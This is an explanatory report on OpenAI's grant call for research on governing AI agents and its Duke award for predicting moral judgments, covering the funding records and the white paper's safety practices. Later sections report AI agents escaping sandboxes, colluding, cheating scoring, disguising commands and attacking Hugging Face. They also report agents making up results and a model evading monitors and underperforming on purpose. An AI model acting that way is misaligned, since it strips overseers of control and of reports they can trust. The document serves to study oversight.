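# OpenAI's research grants on governing AI agents and predicting moral judgments

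## The two grants and the bodies that paid for them

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, has funded outside research on how AI systems ought to behave. In December 2023, it published a web page, *Research into Agentic AI Systems* (2023), inviting proposals for research on AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal through many steps with little human supervision. This invitation ("the agent call") offered between $10,000 and $100,000 per project. In a separate grant ("the Duke award"), OpenAI funded a team at Duke University, in North Carolina, that wants to predict which choices people will judge to be morally right.

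An OpenAI spokesperson referred the technology news site TechCrunch to a press release that put the Duke award at $1 million over three years, according to the site's *OpenAI is funding research into ‘AI morality’*. That is ten times the most that one applicant to the agent call could receive.

The Duke award is also older than many accounts suggest. Duke's register of research grants lists the project, *Making Moral AI*, with a start date of 1 July 2022, more than seventeen months before the agent call opened. People often date the award to 2024 because the press reported it then. The aggregator page Best of AI's *OpenAI is funding research into 'AI morality'* (2024) dates the TechCrunch story to 22 November of that year. A month later, AI News' *OpenAI funds $1 million study on AI and morality at Duke University* (2024) still described OpenAI, in the present tense, as "awarding" the money.

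| Date | Event | Source of the date |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | The Duke award begins | Duke University |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a white paper on governing AI agents and opens the agent call | OpenAI, for the call |
| February 2024 | OpenAI is due to notify successful applicants to the agent call | OpenAI |
| November 2024 | The press reports the Duke award | Best of AI |
| June 2026 | The Duke award ends | Duke University |

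### Agents and moral judgments

Someone who asks a chatbot for a cheap flight to Lisbon gets a paragraph of text. An agent given the same request might search the airlines' sites, compare fares, check the user's calendar and buy the ticket, and it might change its plan if the cheapest flight was full. The difference is one of degree, and OpenAI coined the word "agenticness" for the extent to which a system can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct ...". On this definition, a system can become more agentic in several ways at once: by handling harder goals or more complex environments, coping better with surprises, or needing a person to check its work less often.

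In 2023, OpenAI gave two of its own products, GPTs and the Assistants API, as examples of the trend. GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that users customise for a purpose, and the Assistants API is a set of tools that programmers use to build assistants on OpenAI's models. Both could act with more autonomy than a system that only answers questions. They were less autonomous than an agent that works alone for hours, but they still raised the practical issue behind the agent call. If nobody approves each step, somebody has to decide beforehand which steps the system may take and be able to find out afterwards which ones it took.

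The Duke project is about predicting moral judgments. In this kind of research, a moral judgment is a person's answer when asked which of several options is right or wrong. Suppose a hospital has one donor kidney and two patients who need it. One patient is thirty years younger, and the other has waited four years longer. Someone who picks the younger patient has made a moral judgment, and predicting it means training a computer model to forecast that choice before the person makes it. The Duke researchers have themselves written about algorithms that help decide who should receive a donated kidney, according to *Predicting moral decisions*, a report on the German technology news site heise online.

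To train such a model, researchers need data on human choices. They usually get it through preference elicitation, which means asking people to choose between options, often many pairs in a row, and inferring what they value and how much. In the kidney case, age and waiting time are "morally relevant features", or facts that people think should count. Cases are hard when these features favor different choices. *Duke University moral algorithms funded by OpenAI*, an entry in Civic Tech Field Guide's directory of public-interest technology, describes the project's aim as forecasting human judgments when such features conflict in medicine, law and business.

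A model that predicts moral judgments succeeds when its forecasts match what people go on to choose, even if those people are wrong. A model that correctly forecast every verdict of a prejudiced jury would reproduce the jury's prejudice. A particular doctor or patient may also disagree with most survey respondents, so a model that predicts the group's judgment correctly can still be wrong about the individual's.

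### An open call and an award to a named team

OpenAI ran the agent grants as an open call, publishing the sums on offer, the deadline and the selection criteria before it chose recipients. It wrote on the call's page that "Anyone may apply", though it particularly welcomed academic, nonprofit and independent researchers. Universities passed the news on to their staff. The University of Maryland, Baltimore County, for instance, listed the call in a notice titled *OpenAI research grants*, alongside a second OpenAI programme with a deadline a month later.

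When a funder makes an award to a named team, it agrees on the project with the researchers privately, and the public learns of it afterwards, if at all. No open call for the Duke award has come to light, and OpenAI's description of the relationship fits a private agreement better than a competition. In its tax filing for 2023, OpenAI wrote that it had "forged partnerships" with Duke and several other institutions to sponsor research.

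Companies and charities often award money this way, and there is nothing improper in it. The agent call's questions and selection criteria have been public since it opened, but the list of winners has not been published. For the Duke award, outsiders know who won but have no published terms to compare the work against.

### Which part of OpenAI pays, and what it must publish

"OpenAI" is a name for several legal bodies, and how much the public can learn about a grant depends on which of them paid. A charity governs the whole group, including the commercial companies that build and sell the AI models. It was founded in 2015 as OpenAI, Inc. and renamed OpenAI Foundation on 28 October 2025. The charity itself reported only two employees in 2023 and one in 2024.

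OpenAI's nonprofit is a US charity, so it has to file Form 990 with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority. *Openai Inc*, a page in the investigative newsroom ProPublica's free database of these filings, describes Form 990 as an information return that most tax-exempt organisations must file every year. Charities with less than $200,000 in revenue and less than $500,000 in assets may file a shorter form, but OpenAI's nonprofit had $22.7 million in assets at the end of 2023, well above the limit. The public can inspect the returns. OpenAI's commercial companies file nothing comparable, so a grant from one of them becomes public only if OpenAI or the recipient chooses to mention it.

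On a part of the form called Schedule I, a charity must give the name, address, amount and purpose for each US organisation to which it granted more than $5,000 in the year. The Duke award became public through OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, in which the nonprofit listed thirteen US organisations, including Duke University, with $333,333 for "Research AI Morality". Only New York University received more, with $395,000 for a programme on ethics and journalism. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the return on 13 November 2024, and the TechCrunch story followed nine days later.

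The Duke entry doesn't include a researcher's name, start or end dates, or any sign that the sum belongs to a larger grant. Each return covers one calendar year, so a multi-year award is split across several returns, and $333,333 is one third of the $1 million that OpenAI's spokesperson confirmed. The form also has no place for results, so a reader can connect a published study with the money only through a statement that names the grant and comes from the study's authors, their university or the funder. A study with such a statement is a traced output. Without one, a study by the same researchers may have been funded entirely from other sources.

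The form gives much less detail about grants to individuals. The charity reports the number of recipients and the total amount for each type of grant, but does not have to name anyone. In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit reported one individual recipient in the United States, who received $106,000 under the heading "Research Grants for AI Systems". This money cannot have come from the agent call, despite the similar heading, because the call was still open at the end of 2023 and had a ceiling of $100,000. The 2023 return also lists four grants for "AI Research" to foreign organisations, two in Europe and two in East Asia, but the column for their names is blank.

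The largest gap concerns the commercial companies. In the same return, OpenAI stated that in 2023 it had provided more than $15 million in grants and credits for the use of its models through the for-profit entities that the nonprofit controls. That is nearly six times the $2.64 million in grants that the nonprofit itself reported, and the return does not break it down. According to the general instructions in the IRS's *Schedule I (Form 990)* (2019), a charity must report grants that it makes through a joint venture or a "disregarded entity", meaning a company that the tax authority treats as part of its owner. But OpenAI's nonprofit said in its filing that it had structured the group so that the activities of its for-profit subsidiaries "would not flow through" to it. Whether or not the rule covers grants from those companies, the nonprofit does not list them on Schedule I in practice.

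Duke recorded the giver as OpenAI LP, a commercial partnership, although the nonprofit reported the $333,333. On the page for the agent call, OpenAI did not specify which of its bodies would pay, and said it might grant free use of its products as well as cash.

The nonprofit's next return narrows the answer for the agent call. OpenAI planned to notify successful applicants on 9 February 2024 and wanted projects of three to eight months, so most of the payments would probably fall in that year. In its 2024 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, the nonprofit listed 22 grants totaling $7,610,333. This matches the total it reported for all its grants that year, leaving no remainder that could include payments to unnamed individuals or foreign groups. None of the 22 is labeled as being about agents, and only four are small enough to fall within the agent call's limits. OpenAI listed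 other purposes for those four, such as small-scale farming or a tutoring program for school districts.

The absence means more because the nonprofit does pay for open programmes. The other programme in the Maryland notice, Superalignment Fast Grants, was for research on how people can steer and trust AI systems much smarter than themselves. It accounts for 14 of the 22 lines and about $4.9 million. If the nonprofit had also paid for the agent call, the agent grants would very probably be on the same list, since even the smallest would have been above the $5,000 threshold.

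The most likely explanation is that one of OpenAI's companies paid the winners, given how much the companies gave away in 2023. Some payments may not have gone out until 2025. OpenAI may also have made fewer awards than it had planned, or given some of them as credits. The nonprofit signed its 2023 and 2024 returns in mid-November of the following year, so if it keeps to that timetable, its 2025 return will arrive in about November 2026. That return could show late payments by the nonprofit, to Duke or anyone else, but it would not list grants from the companies.

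## The white paper's seven practices and the questions left for researchers

OpenAI took the questions in its call for agent grant applications from its December 2023 white paper, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*. In it, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues propose seven practices for keeping agents safe and list three dozen questions that they could not answer. The call condensed these questions into a few lines for each practice.

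### What makes a system agentic, and who answers for it

Shavit and colleagues divide agenticness into four components and illustrate each. A system that correctly answers questions about law and programming has more *goal complexity* than one that can only classify the questions by subject. A program that plays every board game expertly has more *environmental complexity* than one that plays only chess. Human customer-service staff have more *adaptability* than an automated phone menu, and a car that drives itself on some roads has more *independent execution* than one that someone must always steer.

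None of these components requires consciousness, a human manner or goals of the system's own. Because agenticness is a matter of degree, writing rules for agents or counting them is awkward. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) had to set a threshold before choosing the 30 widely used products documented in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. Among other things, a system had to be able to use its tools reliably at least three times without help, and to change things on a computer as well as read them. Their counts cover what developers had disclosed by the end of 2025. They did not test the products, so a missing entry may mean that a company has a safeguard it did not disclose.

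Three parties can influence what an agent does. The model developer trains the AI model. The system deployer builds a product around the model, writes its standing instructions and connects it to tools such as email or a web browser. The user starts the agent and gives it a goal. A company can fill more than one role, and a role can be shared by several companies. If a firm builds a scheduling assistant on OpenAI's Assistants API, OpenAI is the developer, OpenAI and the firm are both deployers, and the customer who wants a meeting arranged is the user.

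The white paper uses a hypothetical accident to argue for giving each party its own duties. Someone outside Japan asks an agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. By the time the user notices, it is too late for a refund. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, and the deployer could have made the agent ask before it paid. The user could have denied the agent access to the credit card, and the airline could have required a human's consent. Because all of them could have prevented the loss, each can blame the others, and the loss may fall on someone who had no reasonable way to prevent it.

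The white paper argues that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for every direct harm that goes uncompensated. To make this possible, it proposes that society agree on baseline practices for each party. After an accident, an investigator could then check who had not followed them. Regulators, insurers and courts could all use the same list.

In *Practices for Governing Agentic Systems*, a talk to OpenAI's community forum, Shavit (2024) used the example of Air Canada, whose chatbot had misinformed a passenger about a bereavement discount. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible, but the judge rejected the argument. Shavit welcomed the ruling but did not think society should leave it to judges to work out such norms case by case.

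The white paper does not say how to divide the blame. A hospital's diagnostic agent might leave more responsibility with the doctor who uses it, while a diagnostic app for consumers might leave more with the company that sells it. The paper also leaves out two large subjects, how to train well-behaved models and how to protect agents from hijackers. It states that the seven practices together would not prevent a catastrophe caused by advanced AI.

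### Evaluating suitability for the task

Before anyone relies on an agent, the deployer or the user should find out whether it can do the job. This is harder than testing a chatbot, because an agent may have to get a long series of actions right. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time. If the steps are independent, it will complete the whole task only about 67% of the time (0.98^20). To complete 95% of such tasks, it would need to get about 99.7% of its steps right.

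But the steps of a real task are seldom independent. An agent that misreads a request at the start may get everything afterwards wrong, so its errors cluster in a few runs. With 98% accuracy per step, the agent could complete anywhere from 60% of its tasks, if no two errors fell in the same run, to 98%, if every error fell in the same runs. Accuracy per step may also be different in use, because a tester who checks a step alone gives the agent clean input, while in use it has to work with whatever the previous step produced. The agent may also notice and repair some mistakes, which would raise its completion rate.

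Shavit and colleagues recommend testing each part of an agent's work separately, at least for risky actions such as payments. They describe an early deployer that split a troubleshooting agent's work into gathering information, calculating and reasoning, and tested each one. But they concede that there are few better options than testing the whole agent in conditions as close as possible to real use, and that even this will miss rare events. In its call for proposals, OpenAI asked how to judge whether an agent suits a given use, and what practices could show that it meets a reliability threshold in critical domains.

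Little of the evidence buyers would need is public. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific system cards, which are developers' reports on safety tests, for only four of the 30 products. The developers of 25 products had disclosed no internal safety results, though nine had published scores on tests of the agent's abilities. A report on the underlying model is a poor substitute, because much of an agent's behaviour depends on its tools, memory and instructions. Often no single company can test the whole agent. HubSpot, for example, offers businesses a kit for building agents on OpenAI's models, but it can't foresee every use its customers will find, and the customers can't inspect the model.

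### Constraining actions and requiring approval

"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" proposes that a person approve an action in advance when even one mistake would do too much damage, as with a large, irreversible payment. It also proposes that deployers prohibit some actions entirely, such as controlling weapons, and make agents stop after a set time until someone has reviewed their work.

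The usual objection to this practice is approval fatigue. People who have to approve dozens of actions an hour stop reading them, so their approval still looks like human oversight but no longer protects anyone. Shavit warned in his talk that they end up "rubber stamping" whatever the agent proposes.

Shavit and colleagues would therefore have users approve only the most consequential actions in advance and get a log of the rest, as long as those are easier to undo. They also raise the possibility of a minimum review time. Their proposals leave open when an action should need explicit approval and how designers can give people enough context to decide, and the call included both questions.

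By the end of 2025, developers had no common approach to when an agent should ask for approval. According to Staufer and colleagues, some coding agents asked before editing a file or running a command, while several browser agents asked only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, continued without approval once the user had started it.

Another weakness of banning an action is that the agent may get someone else to carry it out. An agent that cannot buy anything but can send email could persuade a person to make the purchase. The white paper proposes letting agents reach the outside world only through monitored channels and running the more capable ones in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. It expresses doubt that the sandboxes of 2023 would contain highly capable agents.

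In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on cybersecurity tasks when agents escaped their sandboxes, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Three outside researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged messages although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

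The conditions were unusual because OpenAI had given the agents hacking tasks, with weaker safeguards than its public products have, and the model behind most of the activity was for internal research only. Still, developers rely on sandboxes most when they do not yet know what a model can do, and OpenAI's sandbox failed in that situation.

### Setting agents' default behaviours

Instructions leave out many of the user's preferences. Someone who wants help with a cake won't first explain how they feel about spending money or making a mess, so the agent has to make assumptions. Shavit and colleagues suggest that developers build in a few sensible ones, for example that users would rather keep their money and that the least disruptive way to reach a goal is usually the best. An agent that is unsure what the user wants should ask, especially if the answer would change what it does.

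Questions take time, though, and an agent that asks too many is tiresome to use and may collect sensitive information. Knowing the user better doesn't guarantee better behaviour either. Some models pander by giving people answers that match their presumed beliefs instead of less welcome truths. Defaults can also conflict, for instance when an agent can't finish the job without causing disruption. In its call, OpenAI asked the broad question of which behaviours and assumptions developers should instil to make agents safer.

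The default of stopping when a task cannot be done was clearly weak in the July incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from that group. Agents rarely gave up on these tasks. Instead, they looked for ways to cheat the scoring, and they often took on goals that other agents passed to them. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents joined the attack on Hugging Face after writing in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned task. These agents understood the limits of their task, so clearer instructions alone might not have stopped them.

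OpenAI has since reported progress with GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model as better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation built on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI was testing its own product, and the overview gives the ratio but not the number of flags.

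In May 2026, METR documented 44 incidents in which the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, running as agents, acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents broke out of test environments or made up results.

### Legibility of the agent's activity

A user who can see what an agent is doing, and why, has a chance to step in before it does damage. Agents built on language models make this easier because they typically write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, step by step before they act. The white paper suggests that deployers consider showing users this text, together with a ledger of the agent's actions and what it received from websites and other agents. If a malicious website had given the agent false instructions, for example, the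 user could find them in the ledger.

However, the written reasoning may have little to do with what produced the action. Shavit and colleagues cite early research in which models did not always rely on their chains of thought, so a sensible explanation may make users feel safer than they should. Asking the agent to justify itself afterwards doesn't solve this, because it's likely to invent a plausible story. Another possibility is to inspect the activity inside the model's neural network. In answer to an audience question in 2024, Shavit called such work promising but not yet reliable enough to show how a system worked.

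Even faithful reasoning can be too long to read. An agent may write thousands of words for each action, and if a second system summarises them, the user has to trust the summary. The white paper also says that models might one day perform better by reasoning in a compressed form that people can't read. In the call, OpenAI asked how to make an agent's reasoning and communication visible, how to ensure they are faithful to "the logic the agent truly employed", and how users can spot mistakes.

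By the end of 2025, ten of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined showed users a detailed record of actions with visible reasoning, and six more showed a summary of the reasoning. Reasoning later became less informative in OpenAI's Astra model. Its system card reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI uses the term to mean how well someone who reads a model's chain of thought can detect misbehaviour.

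OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what appears in its chain of thought, and less likely to write anything incriminating there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being caught, and it sometimes got through sabotage tasks unnoticed.

OpenAI says the evasion came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade. It saw no sign of hidden messages in innocent-looking text, and it found that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often overall. But OpenAI's standard tests also showed a decline, according to a passage of the system card reproduced in *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. And if Astra's reasoning reveals less, the claim that it misbehaves less is harder to check.

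Some critics worry more about the precedent Astra sets than about Astra itself. The model uses a design called a looped transformer, which passes data through the same layers of the network repeatedly, so it can do more work without writing anything down. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) quotes several safety experts who fear that other companies will copy the technique and take it further, until nobody can follow a model's reasoning. The experts did not necessarily blame the technique for the drop in Astra's monitorability.

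Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher whom the white paper thanks for his advice, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard. Pachocki already believed the method was at risk. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* points out that a year earlier he and other OpenAI researchers had signed a paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile".

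### Automatic monitoring

When an agent writes faster than people can read, another AI system can monitor it. The monitor checks the agent's reasoning and actions and raises an alarm when they don't fit the user's goals. Shavit said in his talk that this was in many ways the most promising of the seven practices.

Monitoring an agent with a second copy of the same model, given different instructions, may double the computing bill if it checks everything the agent writes, and the bill rises further if the monitor writes out its own reasoning. A smaller model is cheaper but may miss mistakes that a larger one would catch, although Shavit and colleagues note that recognising a mistake can be easier than doing the work correctly. Deployers who compete on price have a reason to skimp on monitoring. Monitoring also creates records of what people do with their agents. Users who know about the records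 may censor themselves, and an authoritarian government could use the same monitoring systems to control people.

Someone also has to check the monitor. An attacker can hide instructions to the agent in a web page, which is called prompt injection, and the monitor may obey them too when it reads the page. An audience member in 2024 suggested having another company's model check the work, and Shavit agreed that more independent checks would catch more errors. The call asked applicants how to make monitors reliable and resistant to attack, which failures monitors should look for, and when people still need to watch.

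OpenAI has decided that the cost is bearable, at least for Astra, its most capable model. It monitors all use of Astra by outside customers in which the model operates tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". The investigation of the July incident is less encouraging about reliability. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyse and only six days on site, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They used roughly $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI supplied free.

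The investigators mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said that the AI analysis was often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning and was "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but were not confident they would have detected one. Yet a manual analysis would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had.

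A monitor also needs a truthful record. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators checked, agents had disguised some of the commands they ran, though only on a small scale.

The same incident bears on the call's question about when people still need to watch, because detection did little good until the right people understood what had been detected. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. According to OpenAI, the staff who led the response to a related security incident in early July did not grasp the significance of what the team had seen, and the company restarted its tests.

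### Attributability

The practices so far depend on the developer, the deployer or the user wanting the agent to behave. For cases such as a fraudster running an agent to cheat strangers, the white paper relies on deterrence. If victims and the police can trace an agent to the person who runs it, that person risks being held responsible for the harm it does.

Shavit and colleagues suggest giving each running copy of an agent an identifier, somewhat like a company's registration number, that links it to an accountable person. Most agents could stay anonymous, to limit surveillance, but a bank could refuse to deal with an agent that did not identify itself. The agent might prove its identity with a cryptographic signature. Organisations already vouch for websites in a similar way.

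Criminals would try to forge the identifiers, just as they forge identity papers to open bank accounts. The checks that banks run already produce many false alarms. An identifier also doesn't help someone who never meets the agent, such as the victim of a hacker who used an agent to prepare an attack. The call asked for practical and robust ways to verify an agent's identity, or for other methods of attribution.

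*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) splits the problem into three parts. Identity binding ties an agent or its actions to a legal person. Certification backs up claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use. An agent ID would carry this information so that others could check it. A trusted intermediary could hold the legal person's name and disclose it only for legal action, so binding need not reveal the name to everyone.

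Existing systems can trace some agents to their users. A bank knows its customers, so it knows whose agent is logging in. Many other services know only a pseudonym, and no comparable system lets two agents check each other's identity. An ID is useful only if others recognise it, so attribution is harder to start than a safeguard a company can adopt alone.

Staufer and colleagues found that, by the end of 2025, just seven of the 30 products published stable technical details by which a website could recognise the agent, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests cryptographically. A website can check the signature to confirm that a request came from ChatGPT Agent, but the signature alone doesn't show who gave the agent its task.

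Some companies object to separate treatment for agents. Perplexity, which makes Comet, argues that an assistant fetching a page for its user works "just like a human assistant" and need not obey a website's rules for automated visitors. Amazon, however, threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent.

### Interruptibility and maintaining control

Shavit and colleagues want users to be able to turn an agent off at any time, in case all other safeguards fail. Users could withdraw a particular permission, such as access to a bank account, or end the agent's work altogether. The shutdown should also cover any other agents that the agent has started, and no agent should be able to block or tamper with it.

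Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause problems. If an agent is arranging a meeting of five people and has invited two when its user turns it off, those two will turn up to a meeting that the others don't know about. "Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" proposes that the agent prepare a fallback as it works, such as a script that tells the two guests the meeting may not happen. For complicated tasks, the fallback might have to be a second agent. In its call for proposals, OpenAI asked how to preserve such a "graceful fallback option" when an agent is interrupted during a series of actions.

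Shavit suggested in his talk that a clean-up agent could work through the first agent's log and reverse what it had done. Chan and colleagues likewise propose rollbacks, which are ways to void or undo an agent's actions, and point out that these help even if few others adopt them. Some actions can't be undone, though. Shavit advised keeping agents away from those, or else accepting that nobody can safely turn the agent off and demanding much higher reliability from it. A life-saving service might justify the second option, but he thought the technology was not good enough yet.

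The user may also be unwilling to act, or not know that anything is wrong. The deployer and the company whose computers run the agent could then step in. To do so, they would need some idea of what their customers' agents are doing, which is a risk to privacy. Their power to shut down harmful agents could also be abused to police harmless ones. The white paper also considers agents that nobody can stop, because they have copied themselves elsewhere or because too much depends on them. It proposes settling in advance who would be liable for such agents, so that companies have a reason to prevent them.

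A stop button of some kind is now common. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 products. They found none for four products that run autonomously, and some business platforms only allowed stopping every agent at once.

The July incident exposed a different weakness: OpenAI didn't know what its agents were doing, and could have stopped them earlier if it had. According to OpenAI's timeline, the main intrusion into Hugging Face took place on 11 and 12 July. The company began to stop the test runs on 19 July, after a security alert, and linked them to the intrusion a day later. Nothing in its account suggests that the agents resisted being turned off.

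The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill proposed in the United States, would set up independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous AI models, according to The Indian Express.

### Effects that no single agent causes

The seven practices deal with harm that someone can trace to a particular agent. Shavit and colleagues also describe harms that arise because many people use agents at once, and the call invited research on how to prepare for these.

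*Labour displacement* is the most familiar concern. Earlier software took over routine work, and an agent that adapts to surprises and collects its own information can take over more. Workers might become more productive or lose their jobs, and the skills of those who stay might no longer be rare. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* does not predict which effect will be larger. Small firms could gain expertise that only large firms could afford before, but large firms can afford to run more agents.

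*Adoption races* can push companies into using agents they don't trust. In the white paper's example, a software firm suspects that its competitor lets agents write code without human review. The code is usually fine but occasionally contains a serious security flaw. The firm does the same to avoid falling behind, as do its other rivals, and the whole industry becomes easier to attack, although each firm would have preferred to go more slowly. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from mid-2025 in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. The survey shows how quickly interest has spread, but not whether companies skipped checks to keep up.

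Such races encourage *over-reliance*, in which people trust agents without understanding their limits. The white paper treats this as a consequence of hasty adoption, while the call listed it separately and stressed high-stakes uses. A system that nearly always works is especially likely to cause over-reliance because its users get little practice in spotting its failures.

The *offence-defence balance* is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Computer security still depends heavily on people who watch for intrusions, and they can keep up partly because the number of human attackers is limited. Agents will make everyone's systems less secure if they multiply attacks and do less to help defenders, but will improve security if they make watching and responding easier than attacking. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI wrote that defences would have to work as fast as the agents,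 and that other developers' models, including open-source ones, would soon have comparable abilities.

*Correlated failures* happen when many agents go wrong in the same way at the same time. For example, a lender's chatbot might fail on 1% of applications, which a few employees handle instead. If one fault disables every copy of the chatbot, those employees face a hundred times their usual load, and lending stops. Managers may find it hard to justify keeping spare staff for an event they have never seen.

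Such failures are already possible because nearly all the products in the index rely on three families of models, OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. An outage or a flaw in one of them could affect many products at once. Staufer and colleagues also see a benefit, since evaluators can focus on a few models. Nine of the products explicitly let customers switch between providers.

The white paper also warned that agents might pass failures directly to one another, but it barely explored what happens when many agents interact. Shavit told his audience in 2024 that the subject needed much more investigation. Two years later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents were using a message board, which they had set up themselves, to share methods of cheating.

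## The agent call: terms, recipients and published work

OpenAI wanted answers to the white paper's questions that developers could use within about a year. It offered $10,000 to $100,000 per project, depending on scope, for three to eight months' work. It might also add ChatGPT Plus subscriptions, credits for using its models through its API, or other services.

The largest grant, spread over the longest project, comes to $12,500 a month, and the smallest, spread over three months, to about $3,300 a month. A sum near the top of the range might pay for one researcher and some running costs, which is enough for a small experiment. For example, a team studying approval fatigue could build a mock shopping agent, recruit a few hundred people to supervise it, and count how many bad purchases they approve as its requests become more frequent. The same money would cover little of the cost of training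 a large model or following an industry's workers for several years.

Credits could matter as much as cash in such an experiment, because every step an agent takes costs money. But OpenAI's credits only pay for OpenAI's models, so a team comparing agents from several companies would still need cash for the other companies' models.

### Who could apply, and how OpenAI would choose

The call was open to anyone, but OpenAI would not fund commercial products. It was interested in existing harms that agents could make worse, such as bias and unequal access, and in newer dangers, such as critical failures and loss of human control. It asked applicants to propose solutions as well as measure problems.

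The main test was whether a proposal would lead to "actionable research" on the impacts and risks of agents. OpenAI said it would also consider the proposal's relevance to its areas of interest, the methods, the applicants' background and skills, and "alignment with our mission". That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines such intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Almost anyone proposing a serious safety project could claim to serve the mission, so the mission criterion probably excluded few applicants, but it allowed OpenAI to reject a proposal without finding fault with the research.

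OpenAI was interested in the white paper's seven practices and the wider effects of agents on society, but was open to other questions about governing agents. It preferred solutions that could influence "the immediate development of agentic AI systems", for example in the next 12 months.

Some of its questions suited this preference better than others. In a few months, a team could design and test a way for agents to prove their identity, and a developer could adopt it soon afterwards. The effects of labour displacement, another listed topic, may take years to appear, so a researcher with eight months could do little more than model them or ask employers about their plans.

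### A fast timetable

Applications were open for 37 days, over Christmas and New Year, from noon Pacific time on 14 December 2023 to 9 p.m. on 20 January 2024. UMBC, a Maryland university that told its staff about both OpenAI programmes, posted its notice on 26 December, so anyone who first heard of the call there had 25 days to find collaborators and write a proposal.

OpenAI planned to notify successful applicants on 9 February, 20 days after the application deadline, subject to "compliance checks" that it did not describe. If all the projects had begun that day, the shortest would have ended around 9 May 2024 and the longest around 9 October. Many probably started later, because a university normally has to sign an agreement before its researchers can spend a sponsor's money.

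OpenAI's 12 months, counted from the opening of the call, ended in mid-December 2024. An eight-month project that started on time would have left about two months to influence any product.

### Terms that OpenAI did not publish

On the call's page, OpenAI didn't give a total budget or the number of awards. It also didn't name the reviewers or say whether any came from outside the company. It didn't require recipients to publish their findings, report to OpenAI or acknowledge the grant.

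The contracts may have settled some of these points. Funders often put such duties in the contract rather than in the advertisement, but no contract from this programme is known to be public. Under the advertised terms alone, a researcher could have met every condition by writing a private memo for OpenAI instead of publishing a paper. OpenAI later added a note to the page saying that the programme had closed, but did not add a list of winners.

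### The larger programme announced alongside it

OpenAI announced the Superalignment Fast Grants, for research on AI systems much smarter than people, at the same time as the agent call or a day later. The agent call opened on a Thursday, and the trade news site CIO Dive says OpenAI announced the Superalignment grants on a Friday. The table compares the terms of the two programmes, using OpenAI's page for the agent call and CIO Dive and UMBC for the Superalignment grants.

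| | Agent call | Superalignment Fast Grants |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each grant | $10,000 to $100,000 | $100,000 to $2 million |
| Total budget | Not stated | $10 million |
| Deadline | 20 January 2024 | 18 February 2024 |
| Time to apply | Just over 5 weeks | About 9 weeks |
| Recipients in the nonprofit's 2024 tax return | None identified | 13 institutions |

The largest agent grant, $100,000, was the same size as the smallest Superalignment grant. OpenAI's $10 million Superalignment budget could fund between five and 100 grants. Without a published budget for the agent call, nobody outside the company can work out how many grants it could fund, although ten would have cost between $100,000 and $1 million. An applicant turned down for an agent grant on 9 February still had nine days to apply for a Superalignment grant.

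OpenAI expected AI systems to become much harder to manage within the next decade, CIO Dive reported, and it wanted the Superalignment grants to prepare for that. The agent call was about systems that companies were already building. For the Superalignment grants, OpenAI was particularly interested in making models resistant to deliberate attack and in using AI systems to monitor other AI systems. The agent call also covered this kind of monitoring, so a team working on it could have applied to either programme. The subject of such a project alone would not show which programme had paid for it.

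OpenAI gave the agent call its own application page, deadline and limits, and UMBC listed it separately from the Superalignment grants. Some press coverage merged the two programmes. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is paying researchers to stop superintelligent AI from going rogue*, for example, describes the agent grants as "part of the Superalignment grants".

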